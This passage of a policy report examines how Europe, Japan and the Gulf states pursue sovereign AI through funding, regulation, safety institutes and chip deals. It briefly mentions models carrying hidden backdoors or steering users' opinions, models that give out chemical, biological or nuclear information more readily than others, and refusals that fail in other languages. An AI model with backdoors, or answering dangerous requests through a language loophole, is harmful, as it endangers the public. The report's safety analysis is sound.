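The American companies are much larger. By spring 2026 OpenAI had raised $180 billion, Anthropic $59 billion and Mistral $2.9 billion, according to CNBC figures in European Business Magazine's *Mistral Raises $830M for Nvidia-Powered AI Centres*. Even with September's round, Mistral has raised about 3.5% of OpenAI's spring total. Its 200-megawatt target is 2% of the 10 gigawatts OpenAI plans with Nvidia.

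Europe's models are smaller too. Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as China's Kimi K3. Parameter count is only a rough guide to ability, but American and Chinese models also dominate the LMArena user rankings.

### How far behind is a smaller budget?

Frontier training costs grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, but matching an existing model quickly becomes cheaper. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold each year, so training last year's best model now would take a sixth of the computation. If frontier costs double each year, that model cost half as much as this year's best, and matching it now would cost a twelfth of a current frontier run, or about 8%. If frontier costs grow 3.5-fold, the figure is about 5%.

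The same reasoning gives a rough formula for how far behind a smaller developer will be. If frontier costs multiply by *g* each year and the developer spends a share *s* of what the leaders spend on training, its lag in years is

L = ln(1/s) / ln(6g)

A developer spending a tenth as much as the leaders would be 9 to 11 months behind, and one spending a hundredth as much would be 18 to 22 months behind. Mistral's funding is 3.5% of OpenAI's. If its training spending were also 3.5% of OpenAI's, it would be 13 to 16 months behind. A developer with a fixed budget would keep producing better models but fall another three to five months behind each year.

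This is a simple model, not a measurement of Mistral. It assumes a follower learns better training methods as quickly as the leaders do, and it leaves out salaries and failed experiments. The true lag could be longer if leaders keep their methods secret, or shorter if followers can train on the outputs of better models.

Computing power for one large training run may not be Mistral's main limit. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If each of Mistral's 13,800 new chips performed 10^15 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, they could complete 10^26 operations in 12 weeks. But Mistral also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers, and Anthropic may be able to train a more capable model with the same number of operations.

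### The argument for importing

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers cannot build frontier models and should secure imports. They lack the money, chips, energy and staff, as well as the revenue to fund the next model. Even their most ambitious projects would at most match the computing power the United States had a year earlier. He doubts that a new method will let them avoid the expense, because searching for new methods also takes computing power.

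Leicht's larger concern is political. A government that has paid for a national AI company may make officials and businesses use the company's inferior products to keep it in business. The government may also put off better plans to avoid the embarrassment of admitting failure. He complains that French civil servants start meetings by struggling with a domestic video-call service and then switch to the phone.

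Leicht recommends "compute for access" deals, in which a country hosts data centres in return for government-backed guarantees of access. In his view, a country can protect itself from rising prices by keeping the ability to change suppliers, and from shortages by using several providers and having some chips at home. To withstand a complete cut-off, it needs secure national data centres for sensitive work and a weaker model from a close ally. He suggests that Mistral could be a joint fallback for European countries.

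The cost figures support Leicht's view that Europe would struggle to reach the frontier. But his import deals would protect Europe least against a cut-off. A contract with Anthropic would not have stopped the June order, and the EU has already failed to get a guarantee of access from Washington. Leicht calls a cut-off a "nuclear option" that would badly damage the exporter, but the June order shows that a government may also cut off its allies because of a security problem at home, without deciding to target them.

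Leicht and European governments disagree less than they seem to, because both see a use for a company like Mistral. Leicht wants limited support for it and no protection from foreign competitors, while Macron wants Europeans to favour European technology. Leicht's approach seems better if the European model is meant as a fallback, because hospitals and ministries need to test that they can switch to it but do not have to use it every day.

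### What Galileo cost and secured

Europe has built an expensive alternative to an American service before. The EU built Galileo even though the United States offered GPS to everyone free of charge. The Commission estimated early on that building it would cost a little over €3 billion, but the EU had spent about €10 billion by 2020. Galileo started offering services in December 2016, eight years later than first planned.

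Under the original plan for Galileo, private companies were to pay two-thirds of the cost of deploying the satellites, the same share that the EU now expects investors to pay for InvestAI's gigafactories. Talks with the companies collapsed in 2007, and taxpayers paid instead. The gigafactories may do better, because AI data centres have more commercial customers than a free navigation signal does. But if investors hold back, European governments will face the same choice between paying much more and building much less.

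Europe got what it wanted from Galileo, its satellite navigation system. European governments have an encrypted signal that the United States does not control, and ordinary receivers use Galileo together with GPS. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most users noticed nothing because their devices relied on GPS. A European AI model could likewise be a useful backup even if it were no better than American ones.

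The comparison with Galileo fails in two ways. AI models keep improving, while Galileo's target was fairly fixed. AI also costs more to provide as more people use it, because every answer takes computing power, whereas a navigation satellite can serve a billion receivers for the same price as a million. A European fallback would need enough chips to serve, at the same time, all the hospitals, banks and ministries that switched to it. That need is probably the best argument for the gigafactories, and it doesn't depend on Europe reaching the frontier.

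### Proposals for a joint model

EUROPA is the EU's project to build a joint AI model. A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn will build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). When the contest to choose the developer opened, EuroHPC JU (2026) said the model should outperform leading systems on a range of tasks.

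EUROPA has few resources for that goal. Its prize is up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year, according to The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model*. That is equivalent to using all of it for nine days. The contest's minimum model size is also below the size of Mistral Large 3, which already existed when the contest opened. EUROPA could still be very good at tasks such as translating between Estonian and Maltese, which may be valuable to public services.

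The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a much larger shared laboratory, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory. Reiners notes that the EU and Canada are looking for alternatives to American AI, so Canada might be a partner in a wider project.

By the formula above, a group that pooled money to raise its spending from 1% to 10% of the leaders' would reduce its lag by only 9 to 11 months. Members would also have to agree on where to put the data centres, who could use the model in a crisis and whether to publish its weights. A joint fallback model is a more realistic goal than a joint frontier model, because it can be a year behind and still keep a hospital running.

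### What the spending does for safety

European developers have promised to manage the risks of their models, but their record is mixed. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Mistral and other companies promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks. Mistral was not among the twelve companies that the testing organisation METR listed as having such frameworks at the end of 2025. Mistral also signed the EU's Code of Practice, but its full reports under the Code are confidential.

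In May 2025 Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products, tested two of Mistral's Pixtral models and found them at least 18 times as likely as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to give dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information. These models are now old, and Enkrypt benefits from finding flaws, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model is safer because it is European.

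Little of the new public money seems to come with safety conditions. The Commission says AI developed in the gigafactories will follow EU standards on safety and security. But EuroHPC JU's summary of the conditions for bidders lists requirements for chips, power supply, and energy and water efficiency, and none for testing models. The Commission's announcement of EUROPA covers languages, size and openness but does not mention safety tests.

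EUROPA might avoid the AI Act's strictest duties. The contest favoured designs that use only part of the model for each piece of text. If EUROPA used 40 billion parameters at a time and trained on 15 trillion tokens, training would take about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the Act's threshold. The Commission could still impose those duties by designating the model individually. The Commission should at least test EUROPA before the consortium publishes the weights.

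Governments that help fund the gigafactories will receive computing time in return, and they could reserve some of it for the AI Office and independent researchers to test models. They could also require developers who use publicly funded computing time to let outsiders test their most capable models.

Having a domestic developer may also make AI harder to regulate. In November 2023, after lobbying by Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act. *ИИ нужно проверять, как игрушки* (Бережная, 2026) reports that Macron now says AI needs to be checked, as toys are, and that he praised Mistral at the same time. His government will have to show that it would apply such checks to Mistral even if they delayed a product.

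Another frontier developer could also make competition more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, each of which can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, adding teams can raise the risk of disaster. A European company a year behind OpenAI and Anthropic would put little pressure on them, so this is a weak objection to building a fallback, but a much stronger one to a European project that tries to overtake them.

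## Japan's light regulation and domestic models

Japan imposes almost no binding duties on companies that develop AI. Its government relies on guidelines and good relations with American developers, and spends heavily on Japanese models and computing power to depend less on those developers. A slide in the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) puts the main AI powers on a scale from promoting exports without regulation (the United States) through voluntary measures (Japan) and binding law (the EU) to state control (China).

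### A law without penalties

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect on 4 June, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*. The Act covers any technology that artificially replaces human cognition, inference and judgement. It has no computing-power threshold or separate category for frontier models, so the same provisions apply to a factory's inspection camera and Claude Fable 5. The table summarises the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025).

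| Who | Main duties under the Act |
|---|---|
| National government | Adopt an AI plan, write guidelines in line with international norms, study harmful uses, give guidance and advice |
| Universities and research institutes | Try to do AI research, spread the results and train specialists |
| Companies that develop, provide or use AI | Try to use AI actively, and cooperate with government measures |
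| Citizens | Try to learn about AI and cooperate with government measures |

Companies' only firm duty under the Act is to cooperate, and the Act sets no penalty for failing to do so. Hogan Lovells' *APAC AI Monitor* (2025) describes the companies' responsibilities as non-binding. The Act created the AI Strategic Headquarters, a committee of the whole cabinet under the prime minister. The Headquarters may ask companies for help if it considers this particularly necessary, but the Act gives it no way to make them respond.

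Article 16 requires the government to study cases where AI has harmed people's rights and to give companies guidance based on its findings. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, officials may also publish the name of a company that breaks its obligations. The Act does not mention naming companies, so this power presumably comes from the phrase "other necessary measures" at the end of Article 16.

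The government issued its guidelines on 19 December 2025. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* summarises their general advice, which is to match precautions to risks, involve the people affected, manage a system over its whole life and respond quickly when risks change. Copyright and personal data laws still bind AI companies, but parliament amended the personal data law in 2026 to let organisations pass on personal data without consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development or similar statistical work. The amendment also sets penalties for breaking those conditions.

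Guidelines are quick to change, and no developer has to keep a model out of Japan to avoid them, but they are weak when a company does not want to cooperate. After the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the European Commission could back its questions with fines, while Japan could only have asked. Bad publicity might sway a Japanese company that sells to Japanese ministries, but it would probably have little effect on an American developer following a White House request.

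Japan's light regulation is not unusual. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they mapped in twenty jurisdictions are in binding law. The Japanese rules may become stricter. The cabinet adopted the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) on 14 July, and in it the government promised to keep the Act itself under review because frontier models are making the risks more serious.

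### The Japan AI Safety Institute

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024, three months after its British counterpart. It belongs to an agency of the industry ministry and has no power to demand a model or stop a launch. In spring 2026 it had about 30 staff, some of them shared with other agencies, while Britain's AISI had about 200.

In its April slides, the Cabinet Office reported that J-AISI lacked the people and equipment to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, while institutes elsewhere had their own computing power and tested frontier models before release. It also reported that J-AISI did not check models for hidden backdoors or attempts to steer users' opinions. Japan's national laboratories had considerable expertise in AI safety, but J-AISI could only use their results, not direct their work. J-AISI had therefore mostly produced guides for companies.

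J-AISI's annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), lists guides to evaluation, red-teaming and incident response. It also describes a free testing tool that NEC and other contractors built and J-AISI released in September 2025. The tool turns the guides into ready-made questions and datasets that a company can run on its own system. A bank could use it to check whether its chatbot gives harmful answers, but the tool would not show whether a frontier model can take over a corporate network.

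J-AISI signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, the day the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi. They agreed to share information about evaluations, develop tests together and discuss where the technology is heading. The Cabinet Office's summary does not mention access to unreleased models. Its April slides list as a future task the testing of new products from companies with such memorandums, so J-AISI was not yet testing American frontier models before release.

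The government wants to change this. In December 2025 a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed that developers worldwide commission J-AISI to test frontier models before launch. Takaichi set a target of 200 staff for J-AISI, the size of the British institute. J-AISI received ¥8.8 billion from that year's supplementary budget, 23 times the ¥380 million it received from the previous one. At the exchange rate in the slides, this is about £44 million, or two-thirds of the British institute's 2025 budget.

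Hiring will take longer. Under the roadmap in the slides, J-AISI would have 60 staff in the fiscal year that began in April 2026 and 100, half of Takaichi's target, by fiscal 2028. It is to build a testing environment in the first year and run evaluations after that. The party committee wanted J-AISI to be able to pay more than civil service salaries, and ministries were arranging to lend it 13 officials.

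A larger institute would still need permission to see the models. Size did not protect Britain's AISI from the White House's request in September. J-AISI may do better by offering developers something they lack, such as tests in Japanese. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, and J-AISI has already worked with other institutes to compare safety tests across languages.

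### Where the money goes

In December 2025 Takaichi promised that the government would invest more than ¥1 trillion (about $6.7 billion at ¥150 to the dollar) in AI. An economic package that autumn had already included over ¥400 billion for AI, and J-AISI's ¥8.8 billion was equal to about 2% of that. CNAS's index lists Japan and the United Arab Emirates among the countries with the largest disclosed spending on sovereign AI.

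Most of the planned investment is for things other than frontier models. The July plan cites projections of public and private investment up to fiscal 2040. The English translation is unclear, but the most likely reading is ¥23.1 trillion for "vertical AI" (systems built for one industry, such as shipbuilding or finance), ¥10.5 trillion for "physical AI" (robots and other machines that act in the real world) and ¥68 trillion for semiconductors. On that reading, semiconductors account for two-thirds of the total.

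Japan can therefore spend a great deal and still want its own general-purpose models mainly as a fallback. The July plan aims for "open AI Sovereignty", in which Japan keeps using foreign models but avoids depending too much on any one country or company. It gives priority to government, defence and critical infrastructure, where Japan wants computing power and models that keep working through a disruption. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly think that a country can realistically control where models run, how people use them and what data the models can access, but cannot train models as fast as the leaders do.

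Government advisers had reached much the same conclusion before the US order. A Cabinet Office discussion paper from April 2026 records one adviser's view that Japan was unlikely to win by competing directly with countries that were years ahead and had far larger budgets. Another adviser wanted Japan to back several kinds of model, including language models with new designs, in case robotics proved too difficult.

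The government is still supporting general-purpose models. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the industry ministry planned to give about ¥1 trillion over five years to a new company formed by SoftBank, the AI developer Preferred Networks and others. The company would build a model with about a trillion parameters, roughly a third of the size of China's Kimi K3. The government is also paying for a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer. The research institute RIKEN is developing the machine with Fujitsu and Nvidia, so it will partly depend on American chips.

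If one developer received the whole ¥1 trillion, it would have about 4% of what OpenAI had raised by spring 2026. A developer that spent 4% as much on training as the leaders would be 13 to 16 months behind them, according to the formula used for Mistral. The actual lag would probably be longer, because Japan is spreading its money over several projects and many years.

In December 2024 Japan's National Institute of Informatics, a public research body, released an open model with 172 billion parameters that it had trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the model needed roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations, about a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The institute reported that the model beat GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on tests in Japanese, so even in that language it was about two years behind the frontier when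 it came out.

### The bet on factory data

Japan's plan assumes that data from its factories, hospitals and building sites can give Japanese companies an advantage that American developers cannot easily copy. Much of what an experienced welder or ship designer knows is not on the internet, and a model trained without it may do the job badly. If Japanese companies record this knowledge and train specialised models on it, they can sell products that OpenAI does not have.

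The companies have to collect the data first. One adviser quoted in the April paper complained that Japan had discussed data for years and nothing had changed. The working group admitted that earlier data strategies had not succeeded, partly because staff regard organising data as extra work that mostly benefits somebody else. It hopes generative AI will help, because a model can use fairly messy records and give a company some benefit before all its data is organised.

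The plan could also fail if general-purpose models improve so quickly that they need little specialised data. One adviser argued in early 2026 that the rapid progress of recent years would not continue, but the speed at which Mythos improved on AISI's hacking tests that spring is evidence against this. Progress in hacking may not carry over to fields such as shipbuilding, but it is a reason to doubt that specialised systems will keep their lead for long. Japan's robots and sensors would remain valuable in either case, because even a very capable model needs a machine to do physical work.

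### What the June order changed

During the June cut-off, most Japanese offices could keep using Anthropic's older models. The effect on cyber defence was more serious. According to a Bloomberg report summarised in 杨's *特朗普政府持续限制Anthropic最强模型Mythos，海外机构不可访问*, Japanese banks had been on the list to test Mythos, while European banks had not. By June, 150 organisations in 15 countries had access. After the order ended, Anthropic could not say when its foreign partners would regain access.

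Accounts of the G7 summit mention only a British request for an exemption, and the refusal covered Japan too. Japan had early access to Mythos because its banks were part of Anthropic's programme. This access was better than what European banks had, but it did not protect Japan when the Commerce Department acted.

At least one Japanese company, Tokyo's Sakana AI, saw an opportunity. Constantin reported on 27 June, in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (2026), that it had launched a model marketed as an alternative to Anthropic's. The marketing does not show that the model could find software flaws as well as Mythos.

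The government published a draft of its second AI plan on 19 June, a week after the order. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) linked the draft to the growing danger of cyberattacks using models such as Mythos, and described plans to work more closely with foreign agencies and developers. The revision was planned before the order, however. Takaichi had asked in December for it to be done by summer, and the April paper already mentioned securing "AI sovereignty" and strengthening J-AISI. The final plan does not mention Anthropic or the order.

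The order may still have affected the wording. The passages that the April paper quotes from the first plan are about building an AI industry in Japan and securing the country's autonomy. The July plan adds more practical goals, such as running several models side by side so that a service can continue if one becomes unavailable. MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) also highlights the plan's aim of avoiding dependence on particular vendors or countries.

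GENAI, the government's own AI platform, is the clearest example. It gives 180,000 officials access to AI tools, and the government wants to be able to switch the models behind it. If an order affected only Anthropic, switching to another American developer would be enough. In a wider cut-off, officials would need Japanese or open-weight models good enough for their work. The plan calls for using more Japanese models on GENAI, so officials would learn before an emergency which tasks those models can handle.

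Although Japan is becoming less dependent on American AI for routine work, its cyber policy is making it more dependent on American AI for security. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the final plan calls for constantly strengthening defences against cyberattacks. Under Project YATA-Shield, the government will use frontier models to look for weaknesses in its most important systems. The best models for this are American, and nobody has shown that a Japanese fallback could replace them.

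### The Hiroshima Process

Japan has tried to influence foreign developers mainly through international rules. As chair of the G7 in 2023, it started the Hiroshima AI Process, and that October the G7 leaders agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems. Schwab and colleagues group the process with the EU AI Act because both single out models for their capabilities rather than for a particular use.

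The code lists eleven actions for developers, including testing models for risks before and after launch, watching for misuse, publishing what their models can and cannot do, protecting models against theft, helping people recognise AI-generated content, and investing in safety research. The AI Promotion Act builds on this work by requiring Japan's domestic guidelines to follow international norms.

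In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, opened a public reporting scheme for the code. Developers answer a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security, incident management and content labelling. The OECD published the first 20 reports that April. The participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank, but no Chinese developers.

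Anyone can read the reports, unlike the model reports that developers send to the EU's AI Office. But they describe a company's general practices in its own words, and the OECD does not verify them. A reader can learn whether a developer uses outside testers, for example, but not what those testers found in Mythos 5. The large American developers had already published much of this information, so the scheme probably changed more for smaller companies that had never written down how they manage risks.

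By April 2026, 56 countries and regions had joined the process's Friends Group, which supports the code. A country with no testing body can use the questionnaire at almost no cost, and the common format makes companies easier to compare. This gives Japan some influence over what governments ask developers, but very little over how developers train or release their models.

### Buying power

Japan could gain more influence as a customer. In the July plan, the government says buying AI carefully will help make the AI used in Japan more transparent and trustworthy. It could refuse to put a model on GENAI unless the developer had filed an up-to-date Hiroshima report and let J-AISI test the model in Japanese. This would need no new law, and a contract covering 180,000 officials would give developers a reason to comply. The threat would be weakest for the models Japan wants for cyber defence, because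 it has no good substitute for them.

The plan also aims to make Japan harder to replace as a supplier of chips, equipment and materials, partly to improve its bargaining position. Withholding these supplies to win access or safety tests would hurt Japanese exporters and the Taiwanese factories that make chips for Japan and other countries. Japan's role as a supplier is more useful as a reason for Washington to consult Tokyo before the next order.

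Japan also wants to host an AI summit soon, where it could ask for consultation and earlier testing. It may first have to settle its position, since one participant in the spring discussions about J-AISI worried that the government had no forum for deciding what Japan should seek abroad.

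## The Gulf states' bargain for American chips and models

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia offer the United States capital, cheap energy and political alignment in exchange for AI chips and models. American forces help protect both countries, but neither has a mutual defence treaty with the United States like NATO's. Washington made the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and President Trump announced in November 2025 that Saudi Arabia would become a major non-NATO ally. These titles make it easier for the two countries to buy American weapons and train with American forces, but they don't oblige the United States to defend them. Large American data centres in the Gulf might give Washington another reason to protect the region, but they have also given Iran more targets.

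Energy is the Gulf states' strongest source of bargaining power. Chatham House thinks energy supply could become the main limit on AI by 2030, even for the United States, and that cheap fossil fuels give the Gulf states leverage. At full capacity, the UAE's planned AI campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

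### The UAE agreement and the campus

Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile site with five gigawatts of capacity. That is 25 times the capacity Mistral wants across Europe by the end of 2027. The Emirati company G42 builds the campus and runs it with American partners. The first gigawatt, a $30 billion project called Stargate UAE, involves OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank.

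Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). He also chairs the council in charge of Abu Dhabi's AI policy.

The agreement reserves the computing power for the largest American cloud companies ("hyperscalers") and for other cloud providers that the two governments approve. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centres and sell American-managed cloud services across the region. Emirati ministries can buy those services, but most of the campus's computing power is not set aside for the Emirati state.

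As part of the bargain, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own, according to a White House statement in Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Building five gigawatts of data centres in Abu Dhabi would therefore commit the UAE to supporting at least five gigawatts in the United States.

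The UAE also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to stop others from diverting American technology. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties with China, which goes further than the official statements. G42 had already sold Chinese investments and begun removing Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, then joined G42's board.

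### How many chips

Neither government has published a running total of the chips. The official statements included no number, but in May 2025 sources told Reuters that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Press reports put G42's share at a fifth.

The firmest figure is from November 2025, when the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). If each chip uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 35,000 chips need 70 megawatts, about a third of the campus's first 200 megawatts. At the same power per chip, half a million chips a year would fill the whole campus in five years. Microsoft has separate licences for its own data centres in the UAE.

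Deliveries are harder to trace. *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* (Varghese) links to an announcement by the Emirati ambassador in Washington that a first batch had arrived, but gives no count. Another Abu Dhabi company, Aleria, deployed 16,000 Nvidia chips in August 2026, according to *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (CairoScene, 2026), but some may not be in the Gulf because the expansion included a data centre in the United States. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the first two campus buildings, with 200 megawatts between them, were complete by early December, though finished buildings may still lack some of their chips.

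### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July, ten days after the order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended, the Commerce Department made it much easier to export chips to the UAE. It moved the country into the export-control group that includes most of America's close allies, but kept a special licence requirement for AI chips, with some listed exceptions. The table is based on the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

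| Recipient in the UAE | Treatment for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | Licence needed, with a promise of favourable review |
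| Others, including state-owned companies and government contractors | Licence needed unless the Commerce Department adds them to the list |

G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline or apply again to keep their status. The rule does not specify what this involves. If G42 reincorporated in the United States, it could probably buy chips more easily, but the UAE's most important AI company would then have to obey American orders directly.

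The exemptions also leave the department a way to intervene. Approval does not override the controls on end uses and end users in part 744 of the export regulations, and one of Lutnick's legal grounds for the June letter to Anthropic came from that part. He could probably use the same kind of letter to stop a shipment to an approved Emirati buyer.

The department justified the rule partly by citing the UAE's help during the war with Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the rule to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. Critics saw other motives and risks. MGX had used a digital currency from a company affiliated with Trump's family for a $2 billion investment, and Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted Lutnick to testify about the rule, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). *Trump sblocca i chip per gli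 Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports a fear that Emirati companies could rent the computing power to Beijing.

In November the department acted against such renting worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, so some Chinese business could continue.

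### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns HUMAIN, the national AI company, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025 and chairs. HUMAIN develops Arabic-language models and plans data centres with about six gigawatts of capacity by 2034. The US and Saudi governments signed an AI partnership in November 2025. That same week, the Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips for HUMAIN on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. The UAE's upgrade in July did not extend to Saudi Arabia, so HUMAIN's expansion depends more on individual licences.

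Qatar's deal came later, and its numbers are clearer. On 23 November 2026 the United States approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, of which up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centres there, according to Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). That leaves at least 100,000 for other owners, nearly three times the number approved for G42 a year earlier. Qatar also has a stronger American security promise than its neighbours. Trump's October 2025 executive order treats an attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States, but a later president could revoke it.

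### What a host controls

A government that hosts a data centre can tax the operator, inspect the building, control the power supply and require the operator to keep sensitive data in the country. Local users also get faster answers. If the government owns the chips, it can run open-weight models on them during a cut-off.

The UAE has much less control over a closed model. To serve ChatGPT from Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to load the model's weights onto machines there, but it can keep the weights encrypted and decide who may use the model. OpenAI would still have to obey an order from Washington to stop serving foreigners. The Emirati police could seize the servers, but they would gain little without the decryption keys, software updates and OpenAI's engineers.

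Home governments can also exert control in less visible ways. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, describes a "soft kill switch", in which a home government gets a provider to slow its service, make the model less accurate or replace it with an older version. A foreign customer might not notice, or might take it for a technical fault. Gupta also points out that the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. An American court could therefore order Microsoft to hand over data from a server it runs in Abu Dhabi.

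Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, offer a simple formula for a country's control over its models, which they apply to India and the Gulf:

M = min{1, 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC}

Here *x* is spending on models and *a* is how effectively the country turns that money into ability. *D* and *C* measure its control of data and computing power from 0 to 1, and *θ* is how much the two reinforce each other. Because the formula multiplies *D* by *C*, a country with excellent data but no computing power gets nothing from the last term.

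Singh and Sengupta expect data and computing power to reinforce each other strongly in the Gulf, where governments can afford both. But the result depends on whether *C* includes capacity that foreign companies control. With *θ* at 0.5 and *D* at 0.8, the last term is 0.32 when *C* is 0.8. If foreign companies control four-fifths of that capacity and their share is excluded, *C* falls to 0.16 and the term falls to 0.06. These values are illustrative, but they show why the gigawatts installed in the Gulf are a poor measure of how much computing power Gulf states control.

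### Shares in American labs

Gulf funds own shares in the main American developers. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. HUMAIN put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026.

These shares appear to bring financial returns and good contacts but not control. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board of the business, so outside investors cannot elect its directors. In 2024, an Abu Dhabi fund bought about $500 million of non-voting Anthropic shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX. Anthropic refused to let Saudi Arabia buy any of those shares, citing national security. In a 2025 staff memo published by WIRED, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended taking Gulf money but wanted the investment to be purely financial, so that investors would not gain leverage over the company. None of the funds has announced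 a right to use models that other customers cannot get.

Shareholder votes would not have helped in June 2026 anyway, because a shareholder cannot authorise a company to break export law. Little has been published on how much disruption the US order caused in the Gulf. The campus's first buildings were not finished, and the order did not cover OpenAI, the developer most closely involved in the campus. A month later Washington let the Emirati armed forces buy AI chips without a licence, so distrust of the UAE was evidently not why it had withheld the models.

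### Strikes on data centres

The war between Iran and the US-Israeli alliance began in February 2026. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Gupta calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, so the disruption lasted months longer than the 18-day June order.

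Iran also named 18 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, as military targets. It said they were contributing to the war against it, a claim Gupta considers legally arguable. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with several of the same companies to run AI on its classified networks. Gupta wants companies to keep civilian and military work on separate infrastructure, because a data centre that serves both is harder to protect under the laws of war.

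In April Iran's armed forces released a video that identified Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked. Two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that putting so many chips in a "conflict-prone region" would be "a major unforced error", according to The National (2025). They worried mainly that China might obtain the technology, but the war has supported their point about location.

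Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans. The first gigawatt will probably stay where it is, with better protection, and the rest will probably move to several sites around the country. Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how this would affect the cost or timetable. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and in October an Nvidia executive said the company's plans in the region "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

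Spreading the sites out protects the UAE against missiles but not against an American order, which would apply to every site at once. The UAE could reduce both risks by keeping some computing power under its own control, along with a good open-weight model to run on it.

### Falcon and other domestic models

Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research body, has published open-weight models called Falcon since 2023. Falcon 180B, released in September 2023 with 180 billion parameters, was one of the best open models of its time, and Hugging Face placed it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The UAE was then perhaps a year behind the frontier.

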